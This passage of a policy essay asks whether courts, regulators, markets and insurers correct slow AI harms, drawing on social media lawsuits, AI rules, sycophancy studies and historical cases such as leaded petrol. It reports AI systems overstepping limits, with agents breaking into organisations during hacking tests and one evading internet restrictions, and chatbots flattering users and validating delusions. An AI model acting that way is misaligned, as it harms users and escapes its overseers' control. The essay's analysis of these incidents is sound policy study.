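A deception claim would still require a false or misleading statement. A company that openly warned users that its chatbot might weaken their judgement would be hard to sue for deception. New Mexico's case also shows that deception law is far from a remedy for damaged public knowledge. The state accused Facebook of making false claims about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19, but the jury rejected that part of the case, according to Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*.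 Even if the state had won on this point, Facebook would have been liable for misdescribing its policies, not for the misinformation itself.

These cases took the following times to reach a result:

| Case | First harm or warning | Suit | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaley against Meta and YouTube | Anxiety and depression at age 10, around 2016 | 2023 | Verdict in March 2026, under appeal | About 10 |
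| New Mexico against Meta, over privacy | Political use of the data in 2016 | 2021 | Penalty in October 2026; Meta says it will appeal | About 10 |
| States against Meta, over teenagers | Press reports in 2021 | 2023 | Settlement in August 2026 | About 5 |
| Garcia against Character Technologies | Death in February 2024 | October 2024 | Settlement in January 2026 | About 2 |

The delay in the states' case was longer than five years, because teenagers were using Instagram long before the press reports. Regulators were sometimes quicker. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, fined Facebook $5 billion over Cambridge Analytica in 2019, seven years before New Mexico's penalty (BusinessToday's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026)).

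A ten-year lag might be acceptable for a stable product whose effects people can reverse, but AI products change much faster than that. Kaley's verdict concerned features she had first used as a small child. It arrived more than three years after ChatGPT's release, by which time many teenagers had moved on to confiding in chatbots.

### What discovery reveals

Even a lawsuit that compensates nobody can expose evidence that only the company holds, such as its internal research or its records of how people use a product. In a procedure called discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath.

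The social media trials produced a good deal of such evidence. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that internal studies found young users had harmful experiences at much higher rates than the company admitted publicly. The states questioned the head of Instagram about "Take a Break", a feature that encouraged teenagers to close the app. They said he had promoted it in public although very few teenagers used it. In Los Angeles, Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that internal documents showed Meta knew children under 13 were on Instagram. Journalists can report this evidence, legislators can use it to draft a bill, and other claimants can use it in their own cases. The press also influenced the litigation, since the states began investigating only after the newspaper reports of 2021.

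Discovery has serious limits for slow harms. It normally begins only after a case survives the first attempt to dismiss it, so a claimant who needs the company's data to show an injury may lose before being able to ask for it. Settlements also end discovery early. Meta settled with the states before Zuckerberg was due to testify, and the judge who approved the deal raised concerns about how the company was handling attorney-client privilege, which lets it withhold confidential legal advice (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). In the Raine case, the chat logs that OpenAI cites in its defence are under seal. The auditor in the Meta settlement is therefore valuable, because the states will keep getting information after the lawsuit has ended.

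### How regulators differ

A regulator can act on the 30,000 extra cases of depression without identifying which teenagers they are, and it can act before anyone is harmed. California's AB 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, bans autoplay and personalised feeds for users under 16 from the start of 2027. Teenagers don't have to prove that a personalised feed made them ill, and a platform that breaks the law can be fined up to $50,000 for each user affected.

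Courts can allow or block laws that restrict young people's use of social media. Meta, Google and TikTok have each sued to stop AB 1709, California's teen social media law, arguing that it violates the First Amendment and that Section 230 overrides it (Silberling, *Meta, Google, and TikTok sue California AG over teen social media law*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that platforms would have to check everyone's age and so collect more personal data. The companies may well lose. In August a federal judge again refused to block an earlier California law on feeds for children, and told the companies that predictive algorithms showing "interesting" content are not protected speech (Law360, *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*). France's top court, though, struck down a law that would have barred younger teenagers from social media.

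Acting early has a drawback when the feared harm never happens. In their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Court rulings and executive action later removed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

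Regulators also depend on the legislature for a mandate and money. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed 29 European policymakers, researchers and other AI specialists in 2024. The group broadly agreed that whether European AI rules last will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on their scope or technical details. In the first round, 55 per cent of respondents were especially concerned about concentrated power as a risk to democratic societies, and 46 per cent about disinformation. Both can build up slowly. The panel was small and included few people from industry, so its priorities may not be typical.

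Ojanen and colleagues connect the problem to the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time its effects are clear, people depend on it and changing it is hard. Gradual harms make the dilemma worse because evidence of them arrives especially late.

### The rules so far

By early December 2026 most rules written specifically for AI dealt with disasters or with identifiable failures:

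| Measure | Status | Harm it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | European Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control, with some scope for slower harms |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Harm from many decisions about individuals, including slow harm |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic risks from the most powerful models |
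| California's law on companion chatbots (SB 243) | In force since January 2026 | Discrete incidents, especially self-harm |
| FTC study of companion chatbots | Began in September 2025 | Harm to children and teenagers, including slow harm |
| FTC inquiry into AI companies | An official confirmed it in September 2026 | Safety practices in general |
| White House accord with AI companies | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Mainly catastrophic risks |

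The European Union's powers over general-purpose models are the strongest of these. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order the company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to "society as a whole", which could in principle cover a decline in public trust. In practice, the code of practice that most leading companies have signed concentrates on four dangers, of which only harmful manipulation is close to a gradual harm. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

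These powers were only four months old by early December. Experience with the Digital Services Act suggests that enforcement will be slow. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and issued its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. If an AI case opened in August 2026 took as long, any fine would come in August 2028.

The high-risk duties would do more to correct slow harms, but the EU has delayed them. They apply to software that screens job applicants or helps a public authority decide who gets benefits, and they require records, accurate data and human oversight. They would have helped the disability claimants at the benefits ministry. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has given most such software until 2 December 2027. AI built into products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Ojanen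 and colleagues describe the Commission's proposal, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, as deregulation in response to growing geopolitical competition.

American measures mostly address dangers other than slow harms. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The White House accord commits six companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. The FTC's chatbot study may do more to reveal slow harms. The agency ordered seven companies to explain how they measure their products' effects on young people, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

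### Does general law already cover slow harms?

Defenders of existing institutions can reply that a list of AI laws omits the general laws that also apply to AI. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in 2023, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The largest remedies described here support her claim. The states won their settlement with Meta under consumer and children's privacy laws that don't mention addictive algorithms.

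Employment law can also cover harms that nobody intended. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against job applicants like him. In 2025 a federal judge let him pursue an age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. Such cases can use statistics about thousands of rejections to show a bias that no single rejection would reveal. Competition law is meant to deal with power that companies build up over many years. The US government sued Google in 2020 for illegally maintaining its monopoly in internet search and won in 2024. In 2025 the judge limited the contracts Google could use to promote its search engine and its AI assistant.

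This reply is strong where a slow harm involves deception, discrimination or an abuse of market power, as many AI harms probably will, but it fails where everyone obeys the law. For example, the US statute against age discrimination protects only workers aged 40 and over, so it does not help the 22-year-olds missing from the payroll records. European law also protects younger people, but a firm that stops advertising junior jobs has not rejected any applicants.

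Legislatures can address gradual harms without identifying who caused them. Since 2017, for example, large employers in Britain have paid a levy of 0.5 per cent of their wage bill to fund apprentice training.

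## Do markets punish companies for slow harms?

Competition can correct a harmful product without legislation. Customers leave, and the seller has to improve the product or lose money. This works best when the harm falls on the buyer, the buyer can recognise it, and a better alternative exists.

An accountant might pay for AI software that gets some of her clients' tax calculations wrong. She has to redo the work, she learns of the errors when the tax office rejects a return, and she can choose among rival products, so she will probably switch within months. If enough customers do the same, the supplier will fix the software or close, without a journalist, judge or minister having to intervene. The disability claimants cannot switch, because the ministry buys the software and they cannot take their claims to another ministry.

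### When somebody else bears the cost

The law firms that stop hiring juniors create an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Suppose a firm spends $80,000 to employ and supervise a trainee whose routine work is worth $50,000, for a net cost of $30,000. Once trained, she is worth $100,000 to whichever firm employs her, but half of all trainees leave for a rival. The firm therefore gets back $50,000 on average, which is more than its net cost, so it hires trainees.

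Then AI takes over most of the routine work at almost no cost. The trainee's own work is now worth only $10,000 to the firm, and training her costs $70,000. If C is the net cost of training, V the value of a trained lawyer and q the chance that she stays, the firm hires only if

qV > C,

while the profession as a whole gains whenever V > C. With these figures qV is $50,000, so the firm stops hiring trainees even though each would be worth $30,000 more to the profession than she costs.

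The numbers are invented. Trainees could close the gap by accepting lower pay, but each would have to give up more than $20,000. Clients won't object, because their bills fall. They may notice only years later that experienced lawyers have become scarce and expensive, and by then every firm will have the same shortage.

### Did the market punish Cruise?

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of market correction is the self-driving car. In their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare four companies. Waymo, which had a strong reputation for safety, became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse safety results, and its owner decided to close it. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was too early to say how much its attitude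 to safety would hurt it. They believe differences in safety helped cause these results.

Cruise's decline began with a crash in October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road across the United States. General Motors, its main owner, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

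Customers had little to do with this. The injured woman was a pedestrian, so the harm fell outside the transaction between Cruise and its passengers, and the state grounded the cars before many passengers could leave. Narayanan and Kapoor write that regulation played a "small but helpful role" in the industry, but they also say that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo. The second statement seems closer to the truth. Officials turned a danger to pedestrians into a business problem for Cruise, and competition then completed its decline. General Motors cited the cost of expanding in an increasingly competitive market, and Cruise's former passengers could use Waymo instead.

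This fits the essay's older examples. American meatpackers, mines and steamboat companies neglected safety, which customers could not easily judge, until regulation made them pay for it. Four car companies are also a small sample, and crashes are more sudden and easier to trace than most harms.

### Why users stayed on social media

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media. After a car crash, people can usually tell whether the product failed, and the maker's reputation suffers at once, but researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do. Competition even pushed companies in the wrong direction, because TikTok's success pressured its rivals to fill their feeds with more recommended material. Narayanan and Kapoor add that societies have had over a century to develop expectations about safe transport, and that in the car's early decades, people did not hold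 manufacturers responsible for safety.

Advertisers, not users, pay for most social media, and they want attention. Users who recognise the harm may also stay because their friends are on the app. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American college students would want about $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed. But the same students would pay about $28 on average for everyone, including themselves, to leave. A company that looked only at how many people kept using TikTok would miss this preference.

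### When users like the harm

Markets may fail for a different reason when chatbots agree with users or praise them too much, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. The harm falls on the buyer, and rival products are easy to find, but the buyer may enjoy the flattery and rate the product more highly because of it.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures and trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the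 influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI also tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. The share of users who came back each day and each week had become a key measure of ChatGPT's success, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation.

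The response to the update supports those who trust in correction. *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that users complained about the model's tone within days. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about a day. No court or regulator was involved. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company could correct the product for all of them almost at once, which no carmaker could do. OpenAI also published an account of its mistakes and promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even when user tests looked good. For software that runs on a company's own servers, the correction lag can be very short once the company decides to act.

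But this change was abrupt, so people who had used ChatGPT on Wednesday could compare it with Friday's version. If the same change had arrived in fifty small steps over two years, they would have had no clear earlier version to compare. Some of the trouble did start earlier. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had. OpenAI did not withdraw anything in response to those emails.

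Customer pressure later had the opposite effect. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less sycophantic GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a warmer companion. Within days, the company restored the old model for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Experiments on flattery

The reaction to GPT-4o doesn't show whether ordinary levels of sycophancy do harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first gave 11 leading models more than 11,000 questions and statements about personal matters. The models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who is to blame in a dispute. The forum had blamed the writer of every post, but the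 models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Participants either imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read one AI reply, or discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The team randomly assigned each participant to an AI that supported them or one that told them they were in the wrong. The table compares participants who got the supportive AI with those who got the critical one.

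| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People still preferred the flattering version, rating its answers 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. In the live chat, they said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair". Telling participants that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement, so a simple label is unlikely to solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone probably won't solve it either, and recommend that regulators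 require sycophancy tests before release.

The results are convincing evidence of the immediate effect of one conversation but provide little evidence about slow harm. Nobody followed the participants for a year, and those who said they would return to a chatbot may not have done so. The experiments also had no neutral adviser, and participants may have disliked being told they were wrong more than they liked praise. Still, a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues shows that the flattering replies in the first experiment came from a version of GPT-4o dated November 2024, months before the update that caused the public outcry. The usual level of sycophancy had attracted much less attention than the unusual level that followed the update.

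### What users approve of

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for the same problem in real conversations with Claude. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, replaces their moral judgement with the AI's, or leads them to act against their own values. In one example, users asked for complete messages to send to a romantic partner and appeared to send them word for word.

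They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of them, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with this problem. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

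The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it. But ratings were above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. So users marked the chatbot down for harms they had recognised but not for those they hadn't, as we would expect if market correction depends on customers noticing the harm.

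Companies don't have to train directly on such ratings. They commonly use a preference model, a separate AI system that predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard preference model to choose among them. Selecting more strongly for the answers this model preferred barely changed the share that were disempowering. Anthropic's training signal therefore didn't appear to amplify the problem, which raw ratings might do, but it didn't correct the problem either.

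The ratings are limited evidence because they apply to whole conversations, come only from people who choose to give them, and do not show how the same person would have rated a more challenging answer. The share of risky conversations rose over the year, especially from around June 2025, but Sharma's team could not tell whether this was because the models had changed or because users had become more willing to confide in them.

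### Can insurers and investors put a price on it?

Insurers have an incentive to consider harms before customers notice them. If a company has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing a $50 million lawsuit, its insurer must charge at least $1 million a year to break even. If a safety audit halves that chance, the company can save $500,000 a year in premiums, starting long before anyone sues. Insurers can also refuse to cover companies that skip the audit.

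However, insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, and much slow harm never leads to a claim. If a chatbot makes ten million people a little worse at settling arguments and none of them can sue, the premium stays the same. Policies usually last a year, and many cover only claims made during that year. An insurer writing such a policy in 2026 has little reason to charge for a lawsuit that may be filed in 2036.

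Many companies also rely on the same few AI models, which makes their losses hard to insure. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the risks are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If all the clients use one model that fails for everyone at once, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of a hundred. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but the $1 billion year could bankrupt the insurer. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses from a single AI provider's mistake.

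The newspaper reported that three insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. Berkley's especially broad wording would have excluded claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. In January 2026, new standard forms came into use from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the American industry. The forms let insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability cover but don't require them to.

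In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses caused by an AI tool performing worse than it did at the outset. This could give companies a financial reason to watch for a slow decline in accuracy. It would not address a chatbot that has flattered users to the same degree since its release, because its performance would not have declined.

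Insurance exclusions put some pressure on companies, because a business that has to pay for its own AI failures has more reason to avoid them. But a blanket exclusion applies to careful and reckless companies alike, so no company can earn a discount by behaving better. Insurance would correct slow harms more effectively if insurers could measure them and courts made companies pay for them, but both are currently difficult.

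Investors can consider a longer period than an annual policy covers, since a share price is supposed to reflect profits many years away, but they still give less weight to distant costs. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a $10 billion liability due in ten years is worth about $3.9 billion today, and less than $800 million if investors also think it has only a one in five chance of arising. The lawsuits against Meta show that such costs can become real, but its settlement with the states costs it less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue.

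Pension funds that own shares in almost every large company have a better reason to care, because they lose on their other holdings if AI firms profit by damaging the supply of skilled workers. They could in principle press for change, but they would first have to agree that AI was causing the damage, and economists studying the payroll records have not agreed on that.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies did accept significant setbacks in 2026 to deal with a sudden problem. In July, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its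 largest planned training run of that type until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. It halted cybersecurity tests by outside groups and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters.

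This is good evidence that AI companies can stop profitable work quickly when something goes wrong. It is weaker evidence of market pressure, because the companies acted without waiting for customers to leave. The incidents were also sudden and traceable, which slow harms rarely are.

Competition can also make companies less willing to pause development. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pauses that summer covered only part of Anthropic's work and lasted weeks. To correct a slow harm such as sycophancy, a company might have to offer a product that many users like less for as long as its rivals keep flattering them.

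## How long did correction take with earlier technologies?

People who expect societies to correct AI's slow harms often point out that societies eventually acted on leaded petrol, cigarettes and smog. These cases also show how long correction can take. The table gives approximate dates for six well-known cases. The early dates for leaded petrol come from Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Those for asbestos and ozone come from *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter of a 2001 European Environment Agency report on hazards that governments were slow to control. The other dates are those of the original studies, laws and official reports.

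| Case | First credible warning | Broad scientific agreement | First effective rule | End of the main harm | Years from warning to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | 1961, doctors link it to birth defects | 1962 | 1962, stricter US law on drug testing | 1962 in most countries | 1 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974, chemists publish the hypothesis | 1988 | 1987, Montreal Protocol | Ozone layer still recovering | 13 |
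| London smog | 1936, estimate of deaths if a Belgian disaster recurred in London | 1954 | 1956, Clean Air Act | 1960s | 20 |
| Tobacco | 1939, German study of lung cancer patients | 1964 | 1965, British ban on television advertising | Not ended | 26 |
| Leaded petrol | 1922, letter to the US Public Health Service | Around 1980 | 1973, US limits on lead in petrol | 1996 in the US, 2021 worldwide | 51 |
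| Asbestos | 1898, British factory inspectors | 1964 | 1972, Danish ban on asbestos insulation | Not ended | 74 |

Several of these dates are debatable. If we count from the two large studies of 1950, the interval for tobacco falls from 26 years to 15. Britain had rules on asbestos dust by 1931, and treating them as the correction would cut the interval for asbestos to 33 years, but inspectors rarely enforced them. Such choices change the order of the cases, but correction still took more than a decade in most of them.

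The first rule against a harm may also leave most of it in place. Cigarettes stayed on sale after Britain banned television advertisements for them, and the World Health Organization estimates that tobacco still kills more than seven million people a year. Britain banned asbestos completely in 1999, but people who breathed in the fibres decades ago are still dying from the exposure.

### Leaded petrol

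In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to stop its new engine from "knocking", which happens when petrol ignites too early. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that the lead compound tetraethyl lead prevented this. Ethanol was an alternative but would probably have earned the company much less. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect on busy streets. When the Surgeon General passed on the concern, Midgley replied that General Motors had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. He said the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

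General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the additive on animals. According to Needleman and Gee, the Bureau had to submit its draft reports for "comments, criticism and approval" to the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to make the additive. It also had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead", even in internal letters. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale University, refused to join the study because General Motors was funding it.

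In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey plant died within days, some after violent hallucinations, and another 35 had severe symptoms. New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau published its finding that the animal tests showed no risk to the public. The dean of Harvard Medical School and other critics objected that the Bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time.

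The deaths produced a response within weeks because they were sudden and had an obvious cause. The danger to the public was more gradual. At an official conference in 1925, Henderson predicted that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. The conference led to a brief official study, which found no grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. From 1930 to 1976, about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead (Kovarik 2005, *ETHYL*).

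For several decades, almost all research on the subject came from the industry or from scientists it paid. The most influential of these scientists was Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, who argued that people had always absorbed some lead and that their bodies could cope with it. Comparisons between cities could not easily refute this, because everyone in an industrial country already carried lead and nobody had established how much a person would carry without industrial exposure. The funding therefore affected which questions scientists asked as well as how they answered them.

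The geochemist Clair Patterson, who had been measuring lead to date the Earth, published an estimate of natural lead levels in 1965. He and other independent scientists showed that the level the industry called normal was far above the natural one, hundreds of times higher according to Needleman and Gee. In 1979 Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. He was therefore a party to the dispute that he and Gee describe, and the industry had attacked his work. Later research has confirmed, however, that even low levels of lead damage children's brains.

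Efforts to reduce smog helped bring about the first limits on lead in petrol. American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) feared that someone would invent a converter without platinum, so it also ordered a gradual reduction of lead on health grounds. The Oxford Lead Symposium recounts that companies challenged this order all the way to the Supreme Court and lost. A federal appeals court had held in 1976 that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving that lead in petrol had harmed anyone.

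That ruling is encouraging for people who trust in correction, because it let the agency act before scientists fully agreed. But the limits might well have come later without the converters. Children's blood lead fell quickly once the limits took effect, but the lead already in soil remains there.

### Why ozone was quicker

Midgley also led the team that invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that came into use in the 1930s as a safe replacement for toxic refrigerants and were later used in spray cans. Nobody suspected they could damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light, until the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained how in 1974. The 13 years in the table therefore leave out four decades when the harm was possible but unknown.

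The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. The European Environment Agency says this discovery showed the value of research done out of curiosity, but also that the scientists found the hole largely by luck, while measuring ozone for another purpose.

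In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs. An expert panel confirmed the following March that CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, so the treaty slightly preceded broad scientific agreement. Later amendments required industrial countries to phase out CFCs completely by 1996 and other countries to do so by 2010.

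Governments could agree quickly partly because they all measured success the same way, by the amount of ozone overhead. Measurement also helped them enforce the treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that one banned CFC was disappearing from the atmosphere too slowly. They traced much of the excess to eastern China, where emissions soon fell.

There were also few companies to persuade. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Its CFC sales brought in only around 2 per cent of its revenue, and it could hope to sell the replacements. Other propellants for spray cans already existed, and chemical companies could develop new refrigerants within a few years. Families who bought refrigerators without CFCs hardly noticed the change. But many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too.

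### Fast and slow corrections

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, was even easier to trace. It caused a rare and striking deformity of the limbs, which appeared within months of the mother taking the pills. The German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961, less than two weeks after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned the company and one day after a newspaper reported his suspicions. By then it had harmed roughly 10,000 babies. The harm from asbestos was much harder to trace, because the cancers it causes usually appear decades after exposure, when a worker may have changed jobs several times.

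The London smog shows that a harm can be corrected even when it doesn't come from a few large producers. Millions of households burned coal, and people had complained about the smoke since the seventeenth century. In December 1952, cold, still air trapped the smoke over the city for five days, and the smog killed at least 4,000 people. This sudden disaster gave a long-standing, gradual harm a specific date and death toll. The government partly blamed influenza, but pressure from Parliament led it to appoint a committee. The Clean Air Act followed within four years and helped households switch to cleaner fuels.

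Money probably mattered too. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a large company, but Ethyl and the cigarette makers depended on their harmful products. In 1954 American tobacco companies announced their own research committee, which they used for decades to argue that the link between smoking and cancer was unproven.

Six cases cannot show which of these differences matters most, because the differences tend to occur together, but the cases still help to distinguish between AI harms. Flattery by chatbots shares some features of the ozone problem, since a few companies control the main models, experiments can measure the effect, and a less flattering model is available as a substitute. The loss of entry-level jobs is closer to leaded petrol before Patterson. It has rival explanations, and economists lack a good baseline and depend partly on company data. There is also no obvious substitute,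 because the saving that firms want from AI comes from cutting those jobs.

### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

All six cases involve a substance that people could ban or replace. The British Industrial Revolution is a closer match for a structural harm, because it changed how a whole country worked. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compares output per worker with the average real wage, meaning what a worker's pay could buy:

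| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 to 1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840 to 1900 | +90% | +123% |

Someone who started work at age ten in 1800 was fifty when wages began to catch up. Allen named this first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

Reforms followed slowly. Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799 and made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812. The Reform Act of 1832 gave many middle-class men the vote, and a Factory Act the next year limited children's hours in textile mills and created inspectors to enforce the limits. Wedgwood, a pottery manufacturer, asked the government to extend such rules to his industry, partly so that less scrupulous rivals could not undercut him. Other manufacturers objected, and the extension took about 30 years, until 1867, according to Needleman and Gee. Many urban working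 men first got the vote that year, and unions gained secure legal status in 1871.

Allen attributes the recovery in wages to investment rather than politics. New machines raised the demand for capital, so profits rose at the expense of wages. Factory owners invested part of those profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to grow along with productivity. In Allen's model, the rise in inequality ended itself through corrective feedback that did not depend on voters or courts. Wages had begun to recover before most workers could vote.

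The mechanism also depends on Allen's assumption that capital and labour are poor substitutes for each other, so that more machines make workers more valuable. If AI could do most new jobs as well as the old ones, extra investment might pay for more AI without raising wages.

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts disputes much of this. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), he calculates that Allen's own method gives a 39 per cent rise in output per worker, not 46. He also lists rival estimates of 35 and 46.5 per cent for wage growth between 1780 and 1840, though he sees no good reason to prefer them.

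His main objection is about prices. Labour's share of national income is

labour's share = (w / p) ÷ (Y / L),

where w is the average money wage, p the price level, Y real output and L the number of workers. For p, Allen used the cost of what workers bought, such as bread. Crafts uses the prices of everything Britain produced, including cotton cloth, which was getting much cheaper. With Allen's price index, wages lag far behind output and labour's share falls from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 44 per cent in 1860. With the other index it rises slightly, to 60 per cent. Profits still grew as a share of income, but mainly at the expense of landowners.

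Crafts is right that a calculation of labour's share should use the second index. Allen checked his result against figures in current prices, which avoid the problem, and still found that the share fell from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. But those figures rest on older estimates of output. So it is doubtful that workers' share collapsed. Both men accept that living standards rose slowly for decades, and Crafts attributes this mainly to slow productivity growth and a fast-growing population. He concludes that anyone looking for a historical case of technology sharply reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere".

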